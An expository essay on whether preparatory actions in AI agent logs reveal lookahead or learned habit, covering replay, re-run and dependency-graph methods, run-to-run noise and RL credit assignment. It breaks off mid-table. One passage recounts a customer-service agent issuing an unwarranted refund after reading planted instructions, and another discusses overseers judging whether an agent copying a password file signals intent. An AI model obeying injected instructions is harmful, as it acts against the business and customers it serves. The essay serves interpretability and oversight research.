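# Preparatory actions in the logs of language-model agents as evidence of lookahead

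## Agent logs and the question of whether agents look ahead

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to continue text, works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and seeing the result. People use agents to fix bugs, run experiments and search the web. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex now work for hours or even days at a stretch (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*). During such runs an agent sometimes takes preparatory actions, which are actions whose expected benefit comes mainly through a later step rather than the immediate result. For example, it may read a file it will need afterwards, install a package that a later test requires, or save a copy before a risky edit.

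An agent that prepares for a later step may be looking ahead, just as a person who packs an umbrella on a dry morning is usually thinking about rain. But a model that has learned from many examples of careful work could also reproduce the careful steps without regard to their purpose.

### The loop, the scaffold and the log

The usual design of an agent goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternates between actions and thoughts. An action, such as a search or a command, goes to the environment and brings back an observation. A thought is text that the model writes for its own later use. It does not change the environment and is only added to the context, the text that the model reads before it produces more output. In symbols, the model picks its action a_t from a policy π(a_t | c_t), where the context c_t holds the earlier observations and actions, and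 a thought alters only c_t. So a file that the agent reads early can help later only if its contents, or some note of them, are still in the context then.

Yao and colleagues obtained this behavior mostly without further training. They put one to six worked examples into the prompt, each a human-written record of thoughts, actions and observations. People who write such records prepare for later steps, so the agents had well-ordered work to copy, in addition to anything they learned in training.

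A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the instructions and tools, carries out the actions the model names and returns the results. Anyone who evaluates an agent is therefore evaluating the scaffold and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analyzed 143,209 logs from 117 models at work on programming tasks. Under a generic scaffold, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 made 37.0 percent of its recognized edits with a purpose-built editing tool, compared with 92.4 percent under Claude Code. When Badertdinov and Golubev kept the scaffold the same but raised the reasoning effort of Opus 4.8 from the lowest level to the highest, the share of runs in which it tried to inspect its workspace after the last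 edit rose from 12.7 to 66.8 percent, which made the agent look much more careful. A scaffold can also save copies automatically or instruct the model to read every file before editing it, and credit for those precautions belongs to whoever wrote the scaffold.

A log, or trajectory, is the record of an agent's run. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) defines it as a sequence of triples, [(t_1, a_1, r_1), …, (t_n, a_n, r_n)], each holding a thought, an action and the action's result. Each triple is one step. Real formats add some bookkeeping. For example, Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a common layout for logs from different agents, has fields for the agent's message, its reasoning, its tool calls and their arguments, the results, and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used in the step.

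The reasoning field is often empty or contains only a summary. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, explains that no setting returns the model's raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but many models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that raw reasoning is hidden and summaries are available on request. Developers still receive a count of the reasoning tokens. In one of OpenAI's examples, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens that the model produced were reasoning hidden from the developer.

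Even a log with its reasoning text intact has gaps. The agent may report in its last message that it booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, which is why Anthropic's guide to evaluations separates the transcript from the outcome. A log also covers a single run, and the same agent may behave differently on the next attempt.

Logs also don't mark connections between distant steps. Bouzenia and Pradel labeled about 14,000 pairs of thoughts, actions and results in 120 logs, but only pairs within one step or in neighboring steps, because more distant dependencies are hard to label systematically. Preparation connects distant steps, so their labels don't capture it. Gao and colleagues built a vocabulary for describing what agents do, with 10 actions (one of which is planning), 46 subactions and 120 finer categories. Their software assigns these labels to stretches of the logged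 thoughts and actions. A "planning" label is thus good evidence that a log contains plan-like material, but not that the plan affected the choice of the next action. Badertdinov and Golubev left reasoning text out of their analysis and say explicitly that their findings concern observable workflows, not internal reasoning.

### An invented log

In the invented log below, a user asks a coding agent to give each account in a small web application its own time zone and to set a default zone in the application's settings file. Only the agent's steps are numbered, and the log contains no reasoning text.

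| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the project's files | Folders for code, tests and database migrations; a settings file |
| 2 | Reads the newest migration file | Its name, number and layout |
| 3 | Searches for code that shows times to users | The accounts code, and a test file that imports a clock-faking package |
| 4 | Installs the clock-faking package | Installed |
| 5 | Adds a time-zone field to the accounts code | Saved |
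| 6 | Copies the settings file to a backup | Copied |
| 7 | Runs the time-display test | The test runs and fails: no default zone |
| 8 | Rewrites the settings file, including its database section | Saved |
| 9 | Writes a new migration file that names the previous one | Saved |
| 10 | Applies the migration to a test database | Applied |
| 11 | Runs all the tests | All pass |
| 12 | Reviews the changes and reports to the user | Run ends |

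A migration file is a short script that changes the structure of a database, and in this project each new one must name the one before it. A run of twelve steps is short but realistic. Badertdinov and Golubev found that, on a shared set of 110 tasks, average run length ranged from 12.8 actions for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 54.4 for Opus 4.8 at its highest effort.

The log contains three kinds of preparation. At step 2 the agent fetches information it has no use for until step 9, when it has to name the migration file and follow its layout. At step 4 it meets a requirement of a later step, since the test at step 7 cannot run without the package. At step 6 it saves a copy of the settings file before editing it. A mistake in the file's database section could stop the whole application from starting, and the copy would allow the agent to go back.

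Step 8 succeeds, and no later step restores or opens the copy. The payoff lag is the number of steps between an action and the first later step that depends on it. It is seven for the file and three for the package, but the copy has no payoff lag because no later step depends on it. A backup can still be worth making if it is never used, but the lack of use makes it harder to show from the log alone that the copy served a purpose.

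### Foresight or custom

The agent may have read the migration file because it foresaw that it would write another one, or because reading the newest migration usually comes early in such a job. The same two explanations are possible for the package and the copy.

This section is about ordinary agents, which have no built-in forecast of their own later steps but whose behavior looks as if they did. Two neighboring topics use similar words. The first is assistants that anticipate what a user wants, for instance by offering to book a hotel after a flight. The second is agents designed to forecast their own steps. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned model of the environment in which the agent rehearses several steps before it acts. *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a system called TraceR1 to write out a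 series of future actions, of which a tool executes only the first.

Lookahead means choosing an action because of a represented later step or outcome that the action serves. A later step is "represented" if something in the model's computation or written notes stands for it and influences the choice. If lookahead explains step 2, a representation of the coming migration helped lead the agent to read the old one.

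A habit is a learned tendency to act a certain way when certain cues are present, without considering the later outcome. If habit explains step 2, the request and the sight of a migrations folder were enough to make the agent open the file, whether or not anything in its computation represented step 9.

The terms "goal-directed" and "habit" come from the psychology of learning, where much of the research uses rats. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes goal-directed actions as apparently performed with a representation of the goal in memory, and habits as performed more automatically, without one. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* sets two criteria for goal-directed behavior: it reflects knowledge of how the action leads to its consequences, and the animal wants the outcome at the moment of choice. Habits form through repetition in stable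 surroundings and can persist after their consequences have ceased to matter, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) note in *The evaluation of devaluation*. For a language model, the relevant question is whether the choice depends on a represented outcome, which can be asked without assuming that the model wants things the way a hungry rat wants food. Both explanations may apply to the same action, since a familiar cue and a represented outcome could both push toward it.

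One recent argument, if it succeeded, would show that agents do not look ahead. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether language-model agents can plan over long horizons or can only reason about the next step. They model ordinary step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy. In each state s, the agent takes the action a with the highest local score û(s, a), which measures how good that step looks now. They then prove that whenever the score ranks one action above another, for any horizon of two or more steps, there is some environment in which the greedy agent gets no reward while a better course of action gets an arbitrarily large one.

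Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on questions whose answers lie several links away in a graph of facts. The greedy agent often took a "myopic trap" at its first step, a link that scored well immediately but led to poor results later. A version that simulated a few steps before choosing fell into the trap much less often. When the researchers forced the correct first link, the different strategies performed equally well, and when they forced the trap link, every strategy failed. These results are good evidence that an early choice can determine the outcome of a whole run.

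It is weaker evidence about the agent in the invented log. The model is far less capable than those people now use for long tasks, but the larger problem is that the proof concerns the worst case. It doesn't assume that the local score tracks long-run value, so it doesn't establish what happens when the score does. Suppose that training has given "read the newest migration" a high score at the start of database work. A purely greedy agent will then read the file at step 2, and anyone who reads the log will think it looked ahead. Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning (training by reward) as offline planning that becomes embedded in the model's parameters. A greedy agent can therefore prepare very well in a familiar environment even if it fails badly in an unfamiliar one.

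Whether an agent looks ahead also matters to anyone who wants to leave it alone with a long task. An agent that acts from habit should prepare well when the work resembles its training, but there is little reason to expect it to prepare well otherwise. It might copy the settings file because such copies usually precede such edits, then an hour later run an unfamiliar command that empties a database without backing it up. An agent that looks ahead would tend to make a backup in both cases, provided it could predict the damage reasonably well. A few hundred logs of routine work could look the same for both agents.

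Whether agents look ahead also matters in practice for judging their intentions. Suppose the file copied at step 6 had held passwords. If the agent copied it for later use, the copy is an early warning, and an overseer can stop the run at step 7, before the passwords are used. If the agent copies every settings file it is about to edit, the copy is good evidence about its training but very weak evidence about what it will do with the passwords. Overseers will interrupt a lot of harmless work if they treat every such copy as a sign of intent, and will eventually miss a dangerous one if they dismiss them all as habit.

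## What makes an action preparatory, and how replaying a log can show it

People who call an action preparatory may be claiming up to three things: that its benefit comes at a later step (later benefit), that the later step would fail or go worse without it (dependence), and that the agent took it because of the later step (purpose).

An action is preparatory if it meets the conditions of later benefit and dependence, but it must also meet the condition of purpose to be a case of lookahead. For example, an agent that installs every package it sees imported has prepared for the test that needs one of them, even if nothing in its computation represented that test.

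Replaying a log can show at most that a later step benefited from an action and depended on it. It cannot show why the agent chose the action, because foresight and habit can produce identical logs. To find out why, researchers have to run a different kind of experiment, in which they change what the agent stands to gain and see whether it still acts the same way.

In classical planning, a branch of AI that took shape around 1970, a program receives a list of possible actions and searches for a sequence that reaches a goal. The list gives each action's effects and its preconditions, which must hold before the action can work. Some of these programs store causal links. A causal link from action A to action B, labeled with a condition p, means that A makes p true, B requires p, and no action between them may undo p. The program adds A to the plan because B requires p, so the links show each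 action's purpose. A language model doesn't produce a list of such links. Researchers have to reconstruct them from outside, and the reconstructed links show that B depended on A but not that the model did A to make B possible.

### Removing a step and replaying the rest

The most direct way to find out whether a later step depended on an earlier one is to take the earlier one out and see what breaks. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, turned this into a procedure for training agents. They wanted to find the wasted steps in successful runs so that training could discourage them. For each step t they define a set of dependent steps, D(t), which contains the later steps that become impossible when the agent skips t:

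D(t) = { j : j > t and a_j ∉ A(s_j^(−t)) }

Here a_j is the recorded action at step j, s_j^(−t) is the state the environment would be in at step j if step t had not happened, and A(s) is the set of actions possible in state s.

The procedure works through a successful log from beginning to end. At each step t, it replays the log without t and records the actions that no longer work as D(t). It then replays the log without t, the actions in D(t), or any steps it has already found redundant, and checks whether the task still succeeds. If the task succeeds, t and everything in D(t) count as redundant, and the procedure doesn't test them again. If the task fails, t counts as necessary.

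Removing a step can make a replay fail even when the task didn't require that step, as Wen and colleagues point out. For example, an agent might go to a cabinet, open it, go to the bathroom, come back to the cabinet and take out some clothes. Removing only the walk back makes the task fail, though the agent needed that walk only because of its detour. It helps to test the steps in order from the beginning of the log. The procedure then tests the detour first and, because the task still succeeds without it, leaves it out of all later replays. With the detour gone, the walk back is redundant too.

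Their worked example comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands such as "open drawer 1" and reads the results. The task is to put a clean knife on a side table. In steps 0 to 3, the agent searches two drawers and finds no knife. The rest of the run follows, with payoff lags calculated from the dependent steps that Wen and colleagues list.

| Step | Action | Dependent steps, D(t) | Payoff lag (to the first) | Distance to the last |
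|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Goes to the countertop | 5, 7, 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | Takes the knife | 7, 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | Goes to the sink | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Cleans the knife | none | – | – |
| 8 | Goes to the side table | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | Puts the knife on the side table | none | – | – |

All six steps are necessary. Four of them have dependent steps, and for three of those four the payoff lag is one. Dependence alone is too broad a test for preparation. Under it, walking up to a countertop to take a knife off it would count, as would almost every step of every log, since agents usually build on what they have just done. Walking to a countertop also takes very little foresight when the next step is to pick something up there. A step could be informative about lookahead only if other work comes between it and the step that depends on it.

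The long distances in the last column also need care, because they can reflect indirect dependence. Step 9 fails without step 4, five steps earlier, but only because the agent never got the knife. The only causal link from step 4, going to the countertop, is to step 5, which needs the agent to be there. Taking the knife is the only action in the run that directly supplies something to a step more than one step later.

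Steps 7 and 9 show that a step can be necessary even if no later step depends on it. If the agent skipped the cleaning, it could still put the knife on the table, but the knife would be dirty and the task would fail. Cleaning the knife is not preparatory because its benefit is the immediate result, a clean knife, which is part of what the user asked for. In the drawer search, opening the first drawer did depend on walking to it, but neither action helped to finish the task.

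A payoff lag also depends on what counts as a step. Some scaffolds let an agent install a package and run a test in a single command, which reduces the lag to zero without changing the agent's foresight. Lags are therefore comparable only between logs from similar scaffolds.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long data analyses, uses a similar distance measured backward. Its "dependency span" is the number of turns between a request and the earliest turn it depends on. Accuracy falls as the span grows. An early action with a long payoff lag may therefore not help the agent, because it may fail to recover or apply what it prepared.

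### Luck, double uses and unused backups

Suppose that an agent opens the wrong file by mistake, and twenty steps later needs a setting that it happened to see there. The benefit came later and the later step depended on the reading, yet nobody would say that the agent had prepared. What was missing is any reason, at the time, to expect the benefit. This is why the definition of a preparatory action refers to expected benefit. One can write the expected benefit of an action a_t as

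B(a_t) = b_t + Σ_{j>t} E[g_j | c_t]

where b_t is the value of the immediate result, g_j is how much better step j goes because of the action (zero if step j never happens), and the expectation depends on c_t, the context the agent had when it acted. The action is preparatory if the sum over later steps is positive and larger than b_t. The expectation here is that of a competent observer with the same information, not the agent's own. Otherwise the definition would smuggle purpose back in, and nobody could call an action preparatory without first settling whether the agent looked ahead.

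Many actions have an immediate use and a later one. When an agent runs all the tests before changing any code, the results help it find the bug and also give it a baseline for checking its changes afterward. A rough way to classify such an action is to ask whether it would have been worth taking without its later use. If the tests can reveal the bug, running them probably would have been, so the run is not mainly preparation. If the user has already described the bug exactly, getting the baseline may be the main reason for the run. Some cases will stay borderline, and a study that counts preparatory actions should report them separately.

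Unused backups are the hardest case for replay. If no later step opens the copy, D(t) is empty, the task succeeds without it, and the procedure classifies the backup as redundant. But suppose the risky edit had a one-in-fifty chance of ruining the file, and rebuilding it by hand would have taken an hour. The copy then saves 72 seconds on average and takes about one second to make. Its realized benefit is zero in 49 out of 50 logs, so a researcher who counted only realized benefits would miss nearly all sensible backups.

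This matters for training as well as for counting. Wen and colleagues lower the reward of a successful run in proportion to its share of redundant steps, and they also train on old runs with those steps cut out. In ALFWorld, a small model trained this way solved 92.2 percent of the tasks, compared with 78.1 percent for the same model trained with GRPO, a standard method that gives every step of a run the same credit. But little can go wrong in a simulated kitchen. The same penalty would tend to teach agents that edit real files to skip backups unless they often had to restore one. Even searching the drawers was useless only in hindsight, because the agent didn't yet know where the knife was.

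For precautions, then, dependence has to include what would have happened if things had gone wrong, which the log of a successful run can't show.

### Fixed replay and re-runs

Wen and colleagues use a fixed replay: they run the recorded actions again with one or more of them missing, without asking the model to choose again. This takes little compute. In ALFWorld, their replays took 61.2 seconds per round of training on ordinary processors, about half of the 117.4 seconds needed to generate the runs, and more processors would have made the replays faster.

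However, a fixed replay cannot show whether the agent needed a piece of information. In the invented log, the agent reads an old migration file at step 2 and names that file in a new one at step 9. If we remove step 2, the replay still writes the new file correctly, because the recorded command already contains the name. Wen and colleagues therefore label every information-gathering step necessary by default, including when they moved to ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory where agents spend many steps looking at objects and taking temperatures. Because the label is assumed for these steps, it isn't evidence that the agent needed the information it gathered.

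Fixed replay can also exaggerate dependence. Without the clock-faking package, the recorded test run fails, so the test counts as dependent on the earlier installation. But a live agent would probably read the error message, install the package and run the test again. The run as a whole may therefore have needed the package only at some point, and installing it early perhaps saved the agent two steps.

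Measuring that saving requires a re-run, which restores the situation at one step, changes something and lets the model choose all later actions again. A re-run can also measure how much gathering information helped. If the agent never sees the old migration file, it may open the file later, guess the name or write a migration that doesn't work, and each outcome implies a different value for the early reading. Experiments that delete a document from an agent's context are re-runs of this kind.

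*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes five changes one can make at a given step before letting the agent continue. One can sample the agent's action again from the same model in the same situation, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to a different model from that step on. Because the model may choose differently each time, Shah lets it continue many times after each change and compares the distribution of outcomes to the original run, with confidence intervals.

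Shah designed the system to find the step responsible for a failure. In one example, a customer-service agent reads a message with planted instructions and issues a refund it shouldn't have. The agent had decided on the refund one step before issuing it, although the issuing step looks like the cause. The same five changes would also work for studying preparation. A researcher could test an early file read by replacing the file's contents with an empty result, and test an installation by forcing a different action in its place. To test a backup, the researcher would make the risky edit go wrong.

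Preparations often work together, which makes it hard to divide the credit. If a test needs both a package and a running database, removing either one makes the test fail, so each appears to deserve all the credit and the total comes to 200 percent. If instead the agent has both read a file and written a note of its contents, removing one of them may change nothing, so both look useless. Shah handles such cases with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much difference a step makes over all combinations of the other steps. Shah tried it on an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 of the blame and an irrelevant step about zero, for a total of 0.909 against a true value of 0.91. So far, Shah has validated the estimates only on artificial runs like this one, and the demonstrations use simulated tools, whereas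 real tools have side effects that a re-run can't always undo.

### Deleting a step or redrawing it

Deleting a step from an agent's history puts the agent in a situation it would never have reached by itself. It may find, for example, that it has edited a file it never opened. Its next action may be a reaction to this odd history and tell us little about what the missing step was worth. This objection applies to deletion in general, but especially to re-runs. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, rejects deletion for this reason. He compares it to a known problem in neural network research, where replacing one component's activity with an average value pushes the whole network into a state it doesn't normally enter.

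The usual alternative is to resample the step. The model chooses again in the same situation, so whatever it picks is something it might have done. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on models' written reasoning and found that artificial edits had small and unstable effects on the models' decisions compared with resampling. The paper also studied cases where a model repeats content that has been removed, and measured the content's "resilience" as the number of times one has to resample before it stays away. An early file read could be resilient in this sense, since an agent that loses it may open the same file one step later. If that re-run ends well, it doesn't show that the agent could do without the file.

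Resampling can also mislead, because a step that does nothing can get the same result as the step that decides the outcome. Mahale demonstrates this on an artificial run of four steps. The agent makes a coin flip that has no effect, a retrieval that is equally likely to go well or badly, another idle flip, and a final action that matches the retrieval's result nine times out of ten. The score is the average of the retrieval and the final action, each counted as 0 or 1. If both went well, the score is 1. Redrawing the retrieval lowers the expected score to one half. Redrawing the first coin flip does the same, because the agent then makes all its later choices again, including the retrieval.

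Shah noticed this problem and proposed looking for the last step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference to the outcome, reasoning that the outcome is settled after that. This may work well for finding the step after which a failure can no longer be avoided. It is a poor way to find preparation, because it favors late steps and preparation comes early. In Mahale's artificial run, the rule selected the final action in all 60 trials.

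Mahale's own remedy is to change one step and reuse the original run's random numbers for all later steps. The idle flips then have an effect of exactly zero, while the retrieval still has its effect of one half. The method still fails in about one run in ten, when the final action goes against the retrieval, the two contributions to the score cancel out, and the retrieval also gets a zero. Reusing a language model's random numbers is also difficult once the text of the two runs differs.

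For preparatory actions there is a simpler comparison that avoids some of these difficulties. Restore the situation just before the agent installed the package and let it continue a hundred times. If it installs the package at once in sixty of the runs and does something else in forty, compare the sixty with the forty. All the runs started in the same place and chance decided which way each one went, so a difference in their results comes from the choice at that step. (If the agent writes a thought before it acts, the thought and the action come as a pair, and the comparison can't separate their effects.)

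This only works if the agent sometimes fails to prepare. An agent that always reads a file before editing it will read the file in every one of the hundred runs. Mahale makes the same point about resampling in general, noting that where a model always makes the same choice, the measured effect is zero however important the choice is, and that such a zero is "the absence of a measurement." Unfortunately, researchers would most like to explain the most dependable preparations. To study these, they have to force a different action or remove the preparatory action's result, either of which may put the agent in an unnatural situation.

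### Noise and imperfect copies

Two runs of the same agent may turn out differently even if nothing is changed between them. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 70 problems twice from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests. The prompts were identical to the byte, and the temperature was 0, a setting at which a model is supposed to always pick its most likely next token. The model solved 25 problems the first time and 23 the second. Six outcomes changed, about 9 percent, with four problems going from solved to unsolved and two from unsolved to solved.

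Those were single-shot edits, where the model writes its fix without first exploring the code or running tests. Agents that work in many steps have more chances to diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on all 500 problems in the collection, for 60,000 runs. With the same settings, an agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One of the agents solved 34.4 percent of the problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each problem, it solved 52.9 percent of them at least once and 15.5 percent every time.

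Bjarnason and colleagues also found that runs usually diverged within the first 1 percent of the text. In one case, two runs at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens. Then one agent wrote that it would search for a certain piece of code, and the other that it would check the source code. The first agent looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem. If a researcher had removed an early file read from the failed run, it would have been natural to blame the failure on that removal.

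A single re-run that fails without the preparation is very weak evidence that the preparation mattered. By the standard approximation, detecting a fall in the success rate from 90 to 70 percent takes about 60 re-runs with the preparation and 60 without it (at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power). Detecting a fall from 90 to 40 percent takes about 11 of each. Small samples also mislead in practice. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve the same prediction program, with 52 runs for each combination of agent and model. When they compared combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28 and 44 percent of the time.

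The re-runs also need a control. Restoring the situation and re-running it unchanged measures ordinary noise, but any edit to an agent's history might affect what the agent does, whatever the edit's content. To account for this, the researcher can use a placebo, a change of the same size that shouldn't matter, such as blanking out a file of similar length that no later step used. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, include placebo histories among the four kinds of change they recommend. They mention one earlier system, REFLECT, that tested its repairs against placebo repairs and against repairs made at the wrong step.

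Replaying a log this way assumes that the researcher has restored the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in a simulated environment where tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. They saved the state at 24 points, checked that the restored data matched the saved data exactly, and continued from there. The continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20 percent of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that determined which tool calls would fail. Once they saved that as well, all 24 continuations matched.

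Comparing five copies restored from the same saved state would have missed the error, because they all had the same fault and agreed in every case. Comparing final grades would also have missed it, because the script kept retrying until it succeeded, so the grades agreed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to report how often an unedited replay matches the original run before drawing conclusions from edited ones. No such figure had been reported for any of the earlier replay methods they reviewed, including Shah's.

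Noise affects fixed replay less because no model takes part in it, but the environment must still respond the same way to the same actions. That is a safe assumption for ALFWorld, where the actions so far fully determine the state. Wen and colleagues also assume this for web search, where it is much more doubtful because pages and rankings change from day to day.

### Dependency graphs drawn from the log alone

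A few hundred re-runs for each suspected preparation take a lot of computation. It takes far less to have a language model read the log once and mark which steps depended on which. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, did this with GPT-5.4 on 6,196 logs of agents that answer questions about images. GPT-5.4 linked a round to a later one if the earlier round produced something concrete, such as a name, a number or a web address, that the later round used on the way to the answer. The researchers then cut the rounds that had no link to a later round and trained a model on the shortened logs. That model answered 50.0 percent of test questions correctly, compared with 48.4 percent for a model trained on the full logs, and used about a third fewer messages.

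These results show that the graphs are useful for choosing training data, but they are weaker evidence that the arrows are right. Two other annotating models made somewhat different choices from GPT-5.4 about which rounds to keep, with agreement scores of 0.865 and 0.727, where 1 is perfect. Even with complete agreement, all the annotators could be making the same mistake, because they work from a finished log, and it is easy to come up with a plausible story that connects its parts.

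The graphs also leave out some real influences by design. In an example that Chen and colleagues describe, an agent has to find out who founded SAGE Publishing and who set up its London office. After one search brings up nothing new, the agent writes that the last result added nothing and turns to the company's own history page, where it finds the answer. The search produced no fact that the agent used, so the graph has no arrow from it to the visit, and the search gets cut. This is reasonable for training data, but it leaves out the reason the agent gave for visiting the page. A backup that no later round uses would disappear from the graph in the same way.

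Another approach is to draw the arrows from recorded accesses instead of a model's judgment. Programmers have used graphs that connect each instruction to the ones it relies on to analyze software since the 1980s. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to agent logs and grades each arrow by the evidence for it. An "observed" arrow rests on logged accesses, such as two steps touching the same file. A "declared" arrow comes from extra logging, and an "inferred" one comes from an assumption, such as that every step relied on everything before it. Zhao warns that even an observed arrow shows only that two steps had access to the same thing. An agent may read a file and then overwrite it without using anything it read.

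Zhao also tested whether the arrows carry information about how a run will end. On six collections of logs, he compared graphs with the observed arrows to rewired graphs, in which each step had the same number of arrows but they pointed to different earlier steps. The real graphs predicted failure no better than the rewired ones. The average difference was −0.0003 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, and it was not statistically significant in any of the six collections. The test was narrow because it summarized each graph in four numbers, two of which the rewiring could not change. Still, it suggests that a graph's success at predicting outcomes is not good evidence that its arrows point to the right places.

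Logs are even harder to interpret when related steps are far apart. The benchmark Who&When tests whether a method can identify the exact step that caused a failure, and Shah reports a best accuracy of about 14 percent for models that simply judge the transcript. *DeFA* (2026), a newer method that follows dependencies through the log, reaches 52.7 percent, but only 17.2 percent on logs of 33 to 130 steps. Finding the cause of a failure and finding what an early action was good for are different tasks, but both require connecting distant steps. Preparation with a long payoff lag occurs in long logs, where annotation is least reliable. An annotated graph is therefore best used to list candidate pairs, each an early action and a later step it may have served, to test with re-runs.

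## How a learned habit can produce the same actions

Suppose that re-runs have shown that installing the clock-faking package at step 4 of the invented log really did help the test at step 7. One could then argue that the agent looked ahead:

1. The installation paid off only at a later step.
2. An agent that did not represent that later step would not have installed the package.
3. So the agent represented the later step, and installed the package because of it.

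The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Replays and re-runs can support premise 1, but they provide no evidence about premise 2, which is much harder to defend.

Premise 2 is best read as a claim about probability. Suppose an agent with lookahead would install the package early in 90 percent of such runs, and an agent with good habits but no lookahead would do so in 80 percent. Seeing the early installation then multiplies the odds of lookahead by 90/80, or about 1.1, so it is almost no evidence. If habit would produce the installation in only 5 percent of runs, the factor would be 18. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how often the action would occur without lookahead, and nobody can determine that rate from the log.

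### The digger wasp

The standard example of a preparatory routine that looks purposeful is that of the digger wasp *Sphex*. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the usual version in 1963, and Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter later made it famous. The wasp drags a paralyzed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. People usually conclude that the wasp has no idea what the inspection is for.

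*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who devised the test and published it in 1879, saw one wasp repeat the visit forty times. But in another colony of the same species, the wasps stopped repeating the visit after a few trials and dragged the cricket straight in. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on three days, and each day she repeated the visit a few times, never more than seven, before dragging her prey straight in. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his likely source reported it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

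Jane Brockmann's 1985 study is the most systematic one Keijzer describes. She tested 31 wasps and moved each one's prey up to fifteen times. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four dropped out for other reasons. The repeated visit may also have a use. Some digger wasps use it to turn around, and Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey kept it from getting stuck in the nest.

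The corrected story still counts against premise 2. Twelve of Brockmann's wasps repeated a preparatory routine fifteen times in a row, as one would expect if the sight of prey at the entrance triggers the visit. But the story no longer supports treating repetition as proof of habit and variation as proof of foresight. A wasp may have a reason to go in again, and a habit may weaken after several failures without any foresight. Similarly, an agent that reads the same file twice could be repeating a routine, or it could have reason to suspect that the file has changed.

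### Four sources of preparation without lookahead

Agents can acquire preparatory routines by imitation. Tutorials and command histories written by people generally put the backup before the risky edit, and a model that learns to predict such text learns the order. Developers also train agents on complete runs by stronger models. *Learning to Present* (2026), for example, used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate expert runs for an agent that makes slide presentations. Each run went from research to finished slides. A model that imitates these runs will do its research first because research comes first in them. Opus 4.6 may have been considering the later slides when it chose what to look up, but the imitator can often get the order right without representing any slides.

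Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, can also produce preparatory actions. The reward usually depends only on the final result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes spreading a single outcome reward over the whole run as the main method in current use, and assigning credit to individual turns as an open problem.

In GRPO and related methods, the model attempts the same task several times, and each run's reward is compared with the group's. Wen and colleagues give the usual formula for the advantage of run τ_i:

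A(τ_i) = (R(τ_i) − μ) / σ

Here R(τ_i) is the run's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Leaving out refinements that limit the size of each change, training then moves the model's parameters in the direction

Σ_i Σ_t A(τ_i) ∇ log π(a_{i,t} | c_{i,t})

Training makes every action in a run more likely in the context where the model took it if the run's advantage is positive, and less likely if the advantage is negative.

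Suppose an agent attempts the job in the invented log five times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. In two runs, the agent starts by copying the settings file, never opens the copy, and succeeds. In the other three, it starts with an edit and fails because of a bug in the accounts code, which copying the settings file could not have fixed. The mean reward is 2/5 = 0.4 and the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49. Each successful run therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.49 ≈ 1.22, and each failed run has an advantage of (0 − 0.4)/0.49 ≈ −0.82.

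| Run | First step | Reward | Advantage given to every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the settings file | 1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | Copies the settings file | 1 | +1.22 |
| 3 | Edits the accounts code | 0 | −0.82 |
| 4 | Edits the accounts code | 0 | −0.82 |
| 5 | Edits the accounts code | 0 | −0.82 |

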